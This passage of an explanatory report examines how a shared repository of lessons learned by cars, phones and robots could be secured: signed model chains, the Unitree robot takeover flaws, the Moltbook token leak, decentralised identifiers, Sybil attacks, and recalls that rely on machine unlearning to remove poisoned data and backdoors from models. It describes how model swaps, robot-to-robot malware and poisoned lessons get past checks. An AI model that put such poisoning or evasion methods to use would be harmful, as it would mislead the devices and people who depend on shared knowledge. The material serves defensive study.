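where H is the hash function, Mₙ the new model, Lₙ the list of lessons it has learned since the last version, and Rₙ₋₁ the previous record. The device signs Rₙ with the key in its secure chip. Because each record includes the hash of the one before, nobody can remove or reorder old versions without breaking the chain. A counter in the chip that can only increase prevents malware from restoring an old model with a valid signature.

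The program that requests signatures should be separate from the rest of the device's software. It could request a signature only if every lesson on the list had a validator's approval and the new model had passed a short test. Even then, the signature shows only which device made the version and that nobody has changed it since, not whether the lessons were true.

The manufacturer also has to decide how often to sign. Signing one record for each night of training is manageable, but signing one for each of thousands of training steps would be wasteful. Park and Youm imagine hundreds of millions of phones and computers using the repository. If 100 million of them each put one record on the ledger every day, the ledger would have to accept almost 1,160 records a second. Keeping a chain on each device and occasionally registering its latest hash would be more practical. Park and Youm leave measuring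 the ledger's storage burden to future work.

### The Unitree robots

Malware that spreads directly from robot to robot would bypass the repository. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi on several Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave attackers complete control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to the researchers, an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without any user action.

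That was a warning, and IEEE Spectrum did not report an outbreak. This kind of control would defeat a hash check run by the robot's ordinary software, because the attacker could change the knowledge, the hash and the program that compares them. Makris also warned that an attacker could secretly block new firmware, the built-in software that runs the robot. A repair sent as a normal update might then never arrive.

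The case also shows why it matters who holds the keys. NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), an entry in the official US database of software flaws, classifies one of the weaknesses as a hard-coded cryptographic key, which is one built into the software. If every robot of a model contains the same key, anyone who extracts it from one robot has the key to all of them. Giving each robot its own key would avoid this.

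Separate keys still need careful handling. In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, described further flaws in the G1 EDU. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Unitree's cloud service had released robots' keys without checking who owned the robots, a fault the company fixed in July. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread between robots with only two, in the same room. This supports the claim that such an attack can spread, but gives little evidence of how far it would spread among robots that move around a city.

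The researchers who disclosed the 2025 flaws first contacted Unitree that May and said it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, the company announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. After the 2026 disclosure, SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed a firmware version that fixed the new flaws.

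### What a ledger adds

A supplier could keep its own signed list of hashes without a blockchain, but it could then delete an embarrassing entry or show the validator one list and the cars another. A shared ledger makes both much harder. It also shows that a file with a given hash existed by a certain time.

These guarantees depend on assumptions about who runs the computers that keep the ledger. Park and Youm want a ledger that anyone can read, run by approved computers. They list several ways for the computers to reach agreement, including proof of work and practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), but don't choose one. In proof of work, computers compete to solve puzzles, and the history is safe only if no attacker controls most of the computing power. PBFT relies on votes and works only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty or dishonest.

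With ten computers, PBFT accepts a record when seven approve it. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members. If at most three computers are dishonest, at least one honest computer belongs to both groups and will not approve two conflicting records. This guarantee fails if one company secretly controls four computers. Lui and colleagues add that decentralisation does not automatically make a system more secure, because some participants protect their computers less well than others.

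A public ledger can also harm privacy. Park and Youm say the ledger should record uploads, downloads and removals. If these records name the device, anyone can see, for example, which car learned about which road. Even a hash can reveal the contents of a short note. If a note says which of 10,000 clinics someone visited, an attacker can hash all 10,000 possible notes and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the note before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

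The ledger does not show whether a record was true when it was added. Fraga-Lamas and Fernández-Caramés (2019), in *Fake News, Disinformation, and Deepfakes*, call the forgery of records before they enter the ledger a central problem for ledger-based systems. One early prototype they reviewed could trace a picture's history only if the picture's creator had used the system to document it.

An ordinary hash also changes when a deepfake is saved in a different format, so a banned image can return as an apparently new file. Fraga-Lamas and Fernández-Caramés suggest perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look similar. These can help a repository find copies, but they cannot replace ordinary hashes, because painting a small patch of ice out of a road photograph might barely change the perceptual hash.

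### Signed media and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for recording where media came from. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records how it made or changed a file, computes a hash of the content, and signs the record. The next program can add a signed record that refers to the earlier one. A validator can then check who signed each record and whether anyone has changed the file since.

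A valid signature on a photograph does not show that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a screen can produce a correctly signed photograph of a deepfake. An AI image generator can also sign its output as synthetic, but that signature does not show whether someone will use the image to deceive. Validators therefore have to decide which signers to trust and how much weight to give each signature.

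Records of a file's origin are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's history, and websites may remove attached information when they process an upload. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery, especially since older cameras never created one. A repository could require signed records for dangerous subjects such as braking, but this would exclude honest owners of older devices.

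A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive the loss of attached information. Park and Youm describe AI watermarking as a way to identify generated media accurately, and propose combining it with their system to find and expel devices that produce unreliable content. Watermarking is generally less reliable than this suggests, because a watermark appears only if the generator adds one, and someone running an open model on their own computer can leave it out. Redrawing or heavily editing an image may also damage the pattern.

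Text is a harder case, particularly the short notes that devices exchange. In one common method, the model uses a secret rule to divide its vocabulary into two halves before each word, and slightly favours one half. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words. If g of T words are from the favoured half, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

Unmarked text scores around zero.

| Text | Favoured words | Score | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
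|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | Less than one in 10 million |
| 200 words, after rewriting | 120 | 2.8 | About 0.3% |
| 20 words, unedited | 14 | 1.8 | About 6% |

The 20-word note has the same share of favoured words as the unedited long text, but it is too short to judge confidently whether it is marked. If a repository flagged every note that scored 1.8 or more, it would wrongly flag about 600 of every 10,000 unmarked notes of that length.

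A car could not use even a perfect watermark to separate good lessons from bad, because language models write many of the notes that devices share, including the true ones. A watermark could still help a repository keep generated text apart from original sensor records, which slows model collapse. For a claim about ice, a signed temperature reading from a working thermometer would be better evidence than a note without a watermark.

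## Proving the identity of devices and validators

A digital signature shows which key signed an adapter, but the recipient still has to find out whose key it is. Park and Youm want devices and validators to use a decentralised identifier (DID) to prove they control a key, and a credential to show facts about themselves, such as a car's make and owner.

### How a car proves who it is

A DID is a line of text with three parts: the letters "did", the name of the method that registers it, and a string that is unique within that method. It leads to a DID document, which lists the holder's public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) allows this document to be on a shared ledger, in an ordinary database or on a peer-to-peer network. The DID's controller can change the document, so a car could keep its identifier when a garage replaces the chip that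 holds its key.

A car that wants a lesson from the repository would go through these steps:

1. Its secure chip creates a private key and a public key, and the car registers a DID whose document lists the public key.
2. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks the facts about the car and signs a credential that links them to the DID.
3. When the car requests a lesson, the repository sends it a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
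4. The car signs the number with its private key and returns it with the credential.
5. The repository looks up the car's DID document and checks the signature on the number.
6. It checks the issuer's signature on the credential and confirms that it trusts this issuer.
7. It checks whether anyone has revoked or suspended the credential.

The random number stops an eavesdropper from reusing a signature recorded earlier. The repository needs its own list of trusted issuers because anyone can sign a credential, including an attacker who invents a carmaker and gives it a DID.

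For the last step, *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a long row of ones and zeros in which each credential has a numbered position. A one means the credential is revoked or suspended. The smallest list allowed has room for 131,072 credentials and takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if few entries are ones. The repository downloads the whole list, so the publisher cannot tell which car the repository is checking. Lists for 100 million devices would take up about 12.5 megabytes before compression.

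Some of these standards are finished and others are still changing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* in July 2022 and the status list in May 2025. Version 1.1 of the DID standard became a candidate in March 2026. PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* reports that the rules for looking up a DID document reached the same stage in August and need two independent implementations of every feature. Version 2.0 of the credential format dates from 2025, and W3C (2026) published a working draft of version 2.1 in May.

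People already use credentials of this kind. Biometric Update's *W3C’s Verifiable Credential Barcodes add real-time revocation for physical IDs* reports that California has issued driving licences with signed barcodes since late 2025. A thief could pass a signature check with a clear photograph of such a barcode, because a barcode cannot answer a challenge. A car can be challenged to prove that it holds its private key, so a copied credential is useless without that key. If the thief also has the key, only the status check can stop them.

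### When a car changes hands

Park and Youm's device credential names the developer, the owner and the operator. The owner and operator can differ, for example when a delivery company leases its robots. The credential's history of changes matters because a device keeps its knowledge when it is sold. Suppose Anna's car shares a false lesson in March, she sells the car to Ben in April, and a validator discovers the error in May. Without a dated history, the repository might exclude Ben for a lesson the car shared before he owned it.

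Editing a signed credential invalidates its signature, so every sale requires a new credential. The issuer should confirm the sale with both parties, revoke the old credential and issue another with the longer history. The car should also create a new key, and Ben should take control of its DID document. Otherwise Anna could buy lessons at Ben's expense through an app she hasn't deleted.

A full history would reduce privacy, because it would reveal Anna's past ownership to every repository that checks Ben's car. The car could instead show only its current owner, while the issuer keeps the rest of the history for investigations. This would fit one of Sporny and colleagues' design goals for DIDs, to let holders reveal as little as necessary.

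The credential also does not identify the model the device is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that an attacker could register a valid DID, earn a good reputation and then secretly swap the model. They propose adding a fingerprint of the model, checks on its behaviour over time, and a time-limited authorisation from a person who is accountable for it. This would be difficult for a car that trains every night, because the checks would have to distinguish a swapped model from one whose fingerprint and behaviour had legitimately changed through training.

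### Two kinds of identity theft

A stolen device identity and a stolen validator identity do very different amounts of damage.

| | Stolen device identity | Stolen validator identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Download lessons and share items in the device's name | Approve any item in the validator's name |
| Who is harmed | The owner, who may get the bill or the blame, and anyone who learns from the shared items | Every device that relies on the false verdicts |
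| How it may come to light | Purchases that the owner doesn't recognise | Verdicts that the real validator never issued |
| What has to happen next | Replace one device's key and credential | Replace the validator's, and recheck every verdict since the theft |

Park and Youm prescribe the same credential check for devices and validators. Validators need stronger protection, and a repository can provide it because it has far fewer validators than devices.

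A validator should keep its private key in separate hardware that a thief cannot copy it from. Malware could still ask this hardware to sign a false verdict, as it could with a device's secure chip, so the hardware could have a small screen that shows a person what they are about to approve. Software could also check the public ledger for verdicts in the validator's name that are missing from the validator's own records.

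If a repository requires signatures from several validators, a thief cannot forge an approval with one stolen key. If a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any given validator's key in a year, a repository that accepts one particular validator's signature has a 1% risk of forged approvals that year. If it requires signatures from two out of three validators and the thefts are independent, the risk falls to about 0.03%. The thefts would not be independent if all three validators used the same brand of signing device with the same flaw.

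Usama, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-enabled identity management for IoT*, use a committee for an earlier step, registering devices. Each member checks a proof that the device holds its private key, then votes. As with PBFT voting on a ledger, this works only if fewer than a third of the members are malicious, so the committee needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f malicious ones. The same rule could govern who may become a validator.

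Revocation also has to be fast. Biometric Update describes the W3C's method as "real-time", but the delay depends on how old a status list the repository accepts. Suppose a thief approves a false lesson that 500 cars download every hour. If the repository fetches a new list once a day, up to 12,000 cars could download the lesson after the validator reports the theft. If it fetches one every five minutes, up to about 42 could. The standard also lets a holder supply the list, which protects privacy, but a thief would supply the oldest list that is still valid, so the repository should always fetch the list itself when it checks validators.

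Someone must be available at any hour to suspend or revoke a validator's credential. Longley and colleagues allow an authority other than the issuer to change a credential's status, so an auditor on night duty could suspend a validator while the issuer's office is closed. However, an attacker who gained this power could suspend every validator at once. One way to limit the damage is to let a single auditor suspend a validator for a few hours but require several people to approve a permanent revocation.

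### The Moltbook leak

In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, exposed the credentials of every agent on the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, a first-hand account by Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, explains that the site's public code contained a key to its database. Publishing such a key is normally safe because database rules limit what the key can access. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone could read and change all of its data.

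The database contained access tokens for about 1.5 million agents. A token works like a password, so anyone who had it could post and send messages as that agent, including agents with high reputation scores. Some private messages also contained working credentials for other services, which agents had shared assuming nobody else could read them. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* reports that the hacker Jameson O'Reilly found the exposed tokens independently.

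Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place about three hours later. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the tokens but left them able to edit posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing one. They did not claim that criminals had used the exposure, but they pointed out that it cast doubt on every post, vote and score from that period.

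DIDs would have prevented part of this. A site that uses them stores public keys, and an intruder who reads those keys cannot use them to impersonate an agent, though one who can replace them could. If agents had also signed their posts, readers could have detected edits. But signatures would not have shown whether an agent was really an AI system. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how a researcher joined the site posing as an agent and found mainly spam and scams.

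The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no limit on registrations, so one person could create millions of agents with a short program.

### Why a valid identity does not stop a Sybil attack

Every false participant in a Sybil attack can have a valid DID. Sporny and colleagues intend people to have as many DIDs as they need, because separate identifiers make it harder to track someone across services. Ramil and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost.

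This also undermines committees. A committee of ten honest validators can tolerate three of them turning malicious. If an attacker adds five false validators, the committee of 15 can tolerate only four malicious members, one fewer than the attacker controls. The 3f + 1 rule therefore works only if something limits how many members one person can control.

All the usual defences make each extra identity more expensive, and each has its own drawbacks.

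| Defence | What an extra identity costs | Privacy cost | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Another physical device | A permanent chip key can link everything a device does | Chip and device makers |
| Trusted issuers | Another person, company or registered car, or a forged document | The issuer knows who is behind each identifier | Issuers, who can refuse anyone |
| Deposits | Money tied up for as long as the identity exists | Payment records may identify the owner | Whoever judges when to seize a deposit, and the wealthy |
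| Reputation | Time and a record of good behaviour | Others must be able to link past actions to one identity | Established participants and whoever computes the scores |

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement that it is a genuine chip of a certain type. An attacker who wants 1,000 identities would have to buy 1,000 phones, unless they can extract the attestation key from one chip and use it in software. Manufacturers can protect privacy by giving the same key to a large batch of devices, but a repository could not then block a stolen key without blocking the whole batch. The method also excludes home-built robots. Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their design so that it works on more systems.

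Trusted issuers work better for cars than for software agents, because governments already register each car. However, a corrupt or compromised issuer could create any number of false identities. The repository could reduce this risk by capping the number of credentials it accepts from each issuer and investigating sudden increases.

A deposit costs an attacker less than its face value. A thousand identities with a €50 deposit each would require €50,000, but the attacker gets the money back if nobody catches them. At 5% interest, the attacker loses €2,500 a year in interest. A deposit large enough to deter a well-funded attacker could exclude many honest phone owners.

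Reputation only delays an attacker, who can build up 1,000 good records in parallel by sharing true lessons copied from others. The Moltbook leak showed that an attacker may also be able to steal a good record. Relying on reputation hurts honest newcomers most, because a new car's first warning about ice would count for little, even when it might be most needed.

Usama and colleagues add a test that the device is physically present, which compares a biometric signal, such as an electrocardiogram, with earlier recordings. They report that their system accepted 48% fewer AI-generated forgeries than earlier frameworks. This test could work for a smartwatch but not for a car, which produces no biometric signal. Users also cannot change their heart rhythm if someone steals a recording of it.

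A repository would probably need to combine these methods and count owners as well as devices. If 1,000 robots belong to one company, the repository could count their agreement as one opinion on questions of judgement, while using their sensor readings from all 1,000 places. This requires reliable ownership records, because otherwise the company could register the robots under many names.

### Testing the exclusion rule

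Park and Youm's ban on devices that have produced falsehoods, taken literally, would exclude almost every device that runs a language model. A phone that gives 1,000 answers a day with a 1% error rate produces ten falsehoods a day on average. At the same usage, even a phone that made one error per million answers would have a 31% chance of being excluded within a year.

The rule therefore needs a threshold based on the error rate. Suppose an auditor checks 200 answers from each device and excludes any device with six or more errors. If a normal device has an error rate of 1% and a bad one 5%, the test catches about 94% of bad devices and wrongly excludes 1.6% of normal ones, or 1.6 million out of 100 million. If auditors repeated the test every month, a normal device would have an 18% chance of being excluded within a year. A fair threshold would also give more weight to dangerous errors,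 since a wrong speed limit can do more harm than a wrong restaurant opening time.

It is unclear where the auditor would get the answers. Most of a phone's answers to its owner are private, and collecting them would mean surveillance of millions of people. The repository could fairly judge a device only by what it shares and by others' complaints about it. But a competitor could file false complaints, and busy devices would receive more complaints than idle ones with the same error rate.

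It is also hard to attribute a false note. A signature shows which key signed it, but someone may have stolen the key, the device may have learned the falsehood from another device, or the owner may have requested it. For example, a film student may use a phone to make a labelled synthetic video, which is a deepfake but deceives no one. Paul, Weiss' *Moltbook Part 2* points out that nobody could tell whether an agent on Moltbook had acted on its own, on a person's orders or with malicious intent.

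Investigators may not be able to tell from a single false item whether a device is faulty or malicious, so they would have to look for patterns. A broken thermometer produces temperature errors regardless of who benefits. Falsehoods that consistently favour one company, or that return after a repair, suggest intent. Neither pattern is proof, since a device that learned from a biased source would also produce one-sided errors.

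The distinction matters because exclusion is a bad remedy for a malfunction. A car that has wrongly learned that a bend never freezes needs validated data to correct the mistake, and the rule would cut off its supply. A repository could issue separate credentials for downloading and for sharing, and respond to each case differently:

| Finding | Downloading | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors below the threshold | Allowed | Allowed |
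| Malfunction | Allowed | Suspended until repair |
| Stolen key | Blocked until the owner has a new key | Blocked until the owner has a new key |
| Deliberate falsehoods | Revoked | Revoked |

The W3C's status list supports this, because suspension is reversible and revocation is not. Issuers can also define other status messages, such as "pending review", as long as they fix the possible messages when they issue the credential. Longley and colleagues caution that a status applies only to the credential itself. An issuer may revoke a credential because someone stole the key, so a repository should not treat revocation as evidence that the owner lied.

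Owners also need a right of appeal to someone other than the auditor who excluded them. They should see the evidence, including the items in question and the errors found in them. If the test makes many mistakes, hearing appeals would take a lot of time. If all 1.6 million wrongly excluded owners appealed and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 267,000 hours. The repository could avoid most of these appeals by retesting a device with new questions before excluding it.

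### Would exclusion make fakes cruder?

Park and Youm expect an excluded device to produce cruder fakes because it could learn only from its own data. This assumes that the device needs the repository to make good fakes and cannot get equivalent data elsewhere.

Excluding a device from the repository does not stop its owner from making most fakes. Anyone can download a capable generator of text, images or voices, already trained on far more material than one phone will ever collect. The owner of an excluded device can install such a generator and later replace it with a better one without contacting the repository. They could also buy lessons from the owner of an authorised device or register a second phone. Exclusion might even come too late, because a malicious device could download everything it needs before it shares its first falsehood.

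The argument is more plausible for fakes that depend on local detail. Someone forging sensor records from a particular bend in the road would benefit from genuine records of the same place, and the repository might be the only source. Losing access could make the forgery less convincing, especially as the road changes. This would justify restricting detailed sensor records more tightly than general lessons. Validated data can also help a forger who has not been caught.

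Park and Youm would use watermarks to help expel such devices, but a watermark normally identifies at most the generator, which may run on millions of phones. To identify the right phone, the watermark would have to contain that phone's identifier, and every synthetic picture its owner posted could then be traced to them. A forger can also leave the watermark out, so the easiest devices to expel would be those whose owners had left it on.

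## Withdrawing false knowledge after it has spread

Suppose a validator approves the lesson that a certain bend never freezes, 1,000 cars download it, and one of them skids on ice there. Park and Youm require the supplier to remove unreliable data from the repository. This prevents further downloads, but the 1,000 cars still have their copies. If a car has trained on the lesson, the falsehood is also in its parameters, and deleting its copy won't remove the falsehood from them.

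Shutting down some of the cars may not be enough either. Soltoggio and colleagues warn that once knowledge has spread across a collective, deleting it from a number of agents, or terminating them, "may not be sufficient". They compare this to removing information from the internet. When some agents fail, others still have the knowledge and can pass it to new agents, which the paper otherwise counts as a strength but which also lets false knowledge survive.

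### A recall, step by step

Park and Youm's devices can back up, restore and reset their knowledge, and the repository keeps a download history. However, the design has no procedure for using these features to correct an error. A recall could work like this:

1. An auditor confirms that the lesson is false and finds out when it entered the repository.
2. The repository searches its download history, which links each item to the devices that received it.
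3. It sends those cars a signed notice containing the lesson's hash.
4. Each car quarantines the lesson, which means it stops using and sharing it. Until the repair is finished, it drives as if the bend might be icy.
5. The car restores an older model or retrains without the lesson.
6. It answers questions about the bend in several wordings, then repeats some ordinary tasks to check that the repair has not damaged other skills.
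7. It reports everything it has shared since it learned the lesson, and the repository traces and recalls whatever came from the lesson.

A car should send the report in step 7 as soon as it has quarantined the lesson, because other cars may already be learning from what it passed on. Quarantine is easy if the lesson is a separate adapter that the car can unload. If the car has merged the lesson into its main model, it may have to stop using that model and return to the manufacturer's version.

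### Devices that a recall misses

A car in an underground garage won't receive the withdrawal notice until it reconnects, and it could share the false lesson with a neighbouring car before then. Lessons could carry an expiry date so that an offline car stops using them unless the repository renews them, but the car would then lose true warnings too.

The download history also omits cars that received the lesson directly from another device, a form of sharing that Park and Youm expect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cars in the history are offline, and another 500 cars got the lesson directly from one of the 1,000. The recall then reaches 900 of 1,500 cars, or 60%. If the number of cars newly receiving the falsehood each day was growing by 20% daily before the recall, and the remaining 600 cars continue to spread it at the same rate, that number will return to its pre-recall level in about five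 days.

Merged knowledge is harder still to trace. In peer-to-peer training, repeated averaging soon carries a bad update to devices that never had contact with its source. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe this with a table Q of the weights that N devices give one another. If the weights are symmetric and add up to one for each device, then after k rounds

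‖Qᵏ − J/N‖² ≤ ρᵏ,

where J is a table of ones and ρ is a number below 1 that depends on the network. Every device's influence on every model therefore approaches 1/N. If ρ is 0.5, the squared difference is below 0.001 after ten rounds. A recall of one bad update would then have to include the whole network.

### The cost of a late discovery

Suppose the number of new holders of a falsehood grows by a factor of 1.2 each day. This matches the earlier model of spread when checks stop half of all transmissions and each round lasts one day.

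| Day of discovery | New holders that day, per original holder | Total holders, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 6 | About 32 |
| 20 | About 38 | About 225 |
| 30 | About 237 | About 1,419 |

The daily number of new holders doubles every 3.8 days, so detection time matters as much as detection rate. If a review that always detects the falsehood runs every 30 days, and the falsehood arrives on a random day between reviews, it will have about 279 holders on average when the auditor finds it. A daily check with only a 20% chance of finding it would reduce that average to 31.

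This comparison assumes that each daily check is independent of the earlier ones. A detector that misses the lesson on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too, so the later checks need new evidence, such as drivers' complaints or new temperature readings. If the daily check's chance of success were one in six or less, the average in this model would grow without limit, because the rare falsehoods that go undetected for a long time would reach so many devices.

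### Restoring, retraining and unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data, using less computation than retraining would take.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Certainty that the falsehood is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a saved version | A model from before the device learned the item | Everything learned since | High, if the date is right |
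| Retrain without the item | A clean starting model and all the other lessons | Computing time and storage | High, if every false item has been found |
| Machine unlearning | Usually the false item itself | Some accuracy, and extra testing | Low for most current methods |

Restoring a saved version is the fastest remedy, but that version has to date from before the car learned the false lesson. Storage limits how far back a device can go. A model with 10 million parameters at two bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, so a year of nightly copies needs 7.3 gigabytes. Keeping seven daily, eight weekly and twelve monthly copies would need only 540 megabytes, but the car might lose up to an extra month of learning. A single copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so saving adapters separately would be more practical.

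An old version may also contain other falsehoods that the repository has since recalled, so the car must apply those recalls again after restoring it. If the car's secure chip blocks old versions, the car should sign the restored model as a new version.

Retraining lets the car keep more of what it has learned, because it starts from a clean version and repeats all its later lessons except the false one. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that retraining without a user's data fully removes its influence but requires a lot of computation. A phone that has deleted its old records to save space cannot repeat the lessons.

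Retraining can also bring the poison back. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that investigators often identify only some of the poisoned data, so the new model learns the trigger again from the rest. For example, if car B has reworded car A's false note, a third car that retrains without A's note will relearn the claim from B's. Schoepf and Foster's unlearning method needs only part of the poisoned data to be identified. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

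### Why unlearning often fails on poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an easier task than a real recall. They gave each method a full list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, and the language model GPT-2 on film reviews. Poisoned examples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

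No method consistently matched retraining. The methods worked best against attacks that aimed only to lower overall accuracy. When such an attack poisoned 1.5% of the pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 81.67%. Further training on clean pictures raised it to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% achieved by retraining. But further training usually failed against poison that made the model misjudge particular pictures. A falsehood about one bend is more like that kind of poison, because it hardly affects the car's average performance.

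Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move it back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the model in directions in which clean examples barely move it, so more clean training would not reverse the change.

They also found that membership inference, a common test of unlearning, can be misleading, because it made most of the methods look successful. They then added random noise to some training examples, kept a record of the noise, and checked whether the model still showed traces of it after unlearning. With this test, they found traces that membership inference had missed.

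### Unlearning across a network

Newer research tries to remove data from models that many devices have trained together. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) proposes averaging the malicious devices' recent updates to estimate how they pushed the model, then subtracting updates built from that estimate. This requires a central server with saved copies of the old updates and a small set of clean data, so it doesn't suit cars that exchange models directly.

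Wu and colleagues' method needs neither a server nor old updates. The device that wants to delete data estimates how its model would change without that data, adds random noise to the estimate and sends this correction through the network. Every device then applies 1/N of it. In tests with ten devices, the method took up to 97% less time than retraining. After Wu and colleagues deleted 10% of each device's data in a ring network, accuracy was 86.63% on handwritten digits and 55.28% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.34% and 58.99% after retraining.

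The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, called certified unlearning, that its result is hard to distinguish from that of retraining. The guarantee uses the same inequality as differential privacy, but compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. The proof covers only convex problems, which have no misleading low points where training can get stuck, and training the network used for CIFAR-10 is not a convex problem. The experiments used membership inference to check the results and did not test poisoned data, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would remove a planted falsehood.

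In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) tested whether unlearning could remove a backdoor. Ten devices trained a single model that moved randomly between them, and one device had 1,000 poisoned pictures. During unlearning, that device adjusted the model to fit the poisoned pictures less well, while the other devices trained it normally. The backdoor's success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

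The benefit over ordinary training on clean data is less clear. In the main comparison, ordinary training left the backdoor working on about 18% of marked digits and 25% to 30% of marked CIFAR-10 pictures. But in another test, which left out the added noise and the limit on how much the model could change, both methods reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10% to 11%, and the new method's only advantage was speed. When the model stayed on the poisoned device throughout, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary digits also fell to 10%.

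These results are compatible with Pawelczyk and colleagues' findings. The model in Lamri and Maniatakos's experiment made 100 visits during unlearning, as many as in its original training, so its unlearning budget was much larger than 10%. The experiment also tested only one kind of backdoor.

Both decentralised methods depend on the device that supplied the bad data. In one, this device computes the correction, and in the other, it takes the steps that move the model away from the poisoned data. A malicious car could refuse to do either. An auditor with a copy of the poisoned data might be able to do the work instead, so the repository should keep withdrawn lessons in sealed storage where no device can learn from them.

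A successful repair may not last. Devices often train a little more after unlearning to recover lost accuracy, and *FedCARE* (2026) warns that this can bring back the removed knowledge. It reduces the risk by freezing most of the model during recovery and blocking changes that would move it back towards its old state. A car that trains every night faces a similar risk long after the repair, so it should repeat the tests weeks later. The tests should also vary their inputs, because *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one, even when all the data were clean.

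### Deleting a stored memory

If a car has saved the false note only in a document store, it can delete the note and its entry in the search index. The note then cannot appear in later answers, and deleting it does not affect the model's other skills.

The car still has to find the copies of the claim, which may be in a backup, a saved conversation, a summary the car wrote or a note it sent to another device. Searching for the original's hash finds exact copies but not reworded ones. The car could instead search the store for the claim itself and review the closest matches. It cannot delete every match automatically, because the results would also include a true note that the bend does freeze.

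A backup can also restore a deleted note the next time the car synchronises its files. To prevent this, the car should keep a list of the hashes of withdrawn notes and check every restored file against it. The car should also add a correction if it has good evidence for one, because deleting the only note on a subject leaves a gap that the next false note could fill.

### Permanent records and the right to deletion

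A ledger that nobody can rewrite helps auditors but causes problems when someone has a right to have their personal data deleted. If the ledger contained a voice recording, every computer with a copy of the ledger would hold the recording permanently.

Park and Youm's design largely avoids this problem by keeping the files off the ledger and storing only their hashes there. The supplier can then delete a file, and the remaining hash cannot reproduce it. If the file is a short note, the supplier should also delete the random number that protects the hash against guessing. In a recall, devices can use the remaining hash to recognise exact copies of the withdrawn file.

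The download history is a harder case because it can reveal a car's interests and movements. Park and Youm's paper puts this history on the ledger in one passage and in off-chain storage in another. Off-chain storage would be better because the repository could delete entries once nobody is likely to be using the lesson. If it deleted them too early, it could no longer notify recipients of an error.

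*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes systems that record deletions and the history of models on a ledger. Some use redactable ledgers, which authorised parties can edit. These parties can delete personal data recorded by mistake, but everyone else has to trust them.

### Requirements for recovery

Devices and repositories need lineage records, which list the sources of every lesson. If car B's note names car A's note as its source, a recall of A's note can find B's automatically. A compromised car could leave out a source, so a recall should also search for similar claims. Lineage is less useful for models that devices have averaged many times, because each one descends from almost every earlier update. Important lessons should therefore stay in separate adapters where possible.

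Each device also needs backups from before its recent lessons, each with a signed list of what the device had learned by then. The manufacturer should decide how long to keep them based on how long falsehoods usually go unnoticed. If it often takes 60 days to discover a falsehood, keeping backups for a month is not enough.

The recall channel needs as much protection as the repository, because an attacker could use it to erase true knowledge. A false notice that withdrew a genuine ice warning could be as dangerous as a false lesson. One auditor's signature could be enough to quarantine a lesson for a few days, but permanent removal should require several signatures and published evidence. The sealed copy would let the repository reinstate a lesson withdrawn by mistake. A notice should only identify the lesson and never contain new parameters, because an attacker could otherwise use a fake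 correction to poison every recipient.

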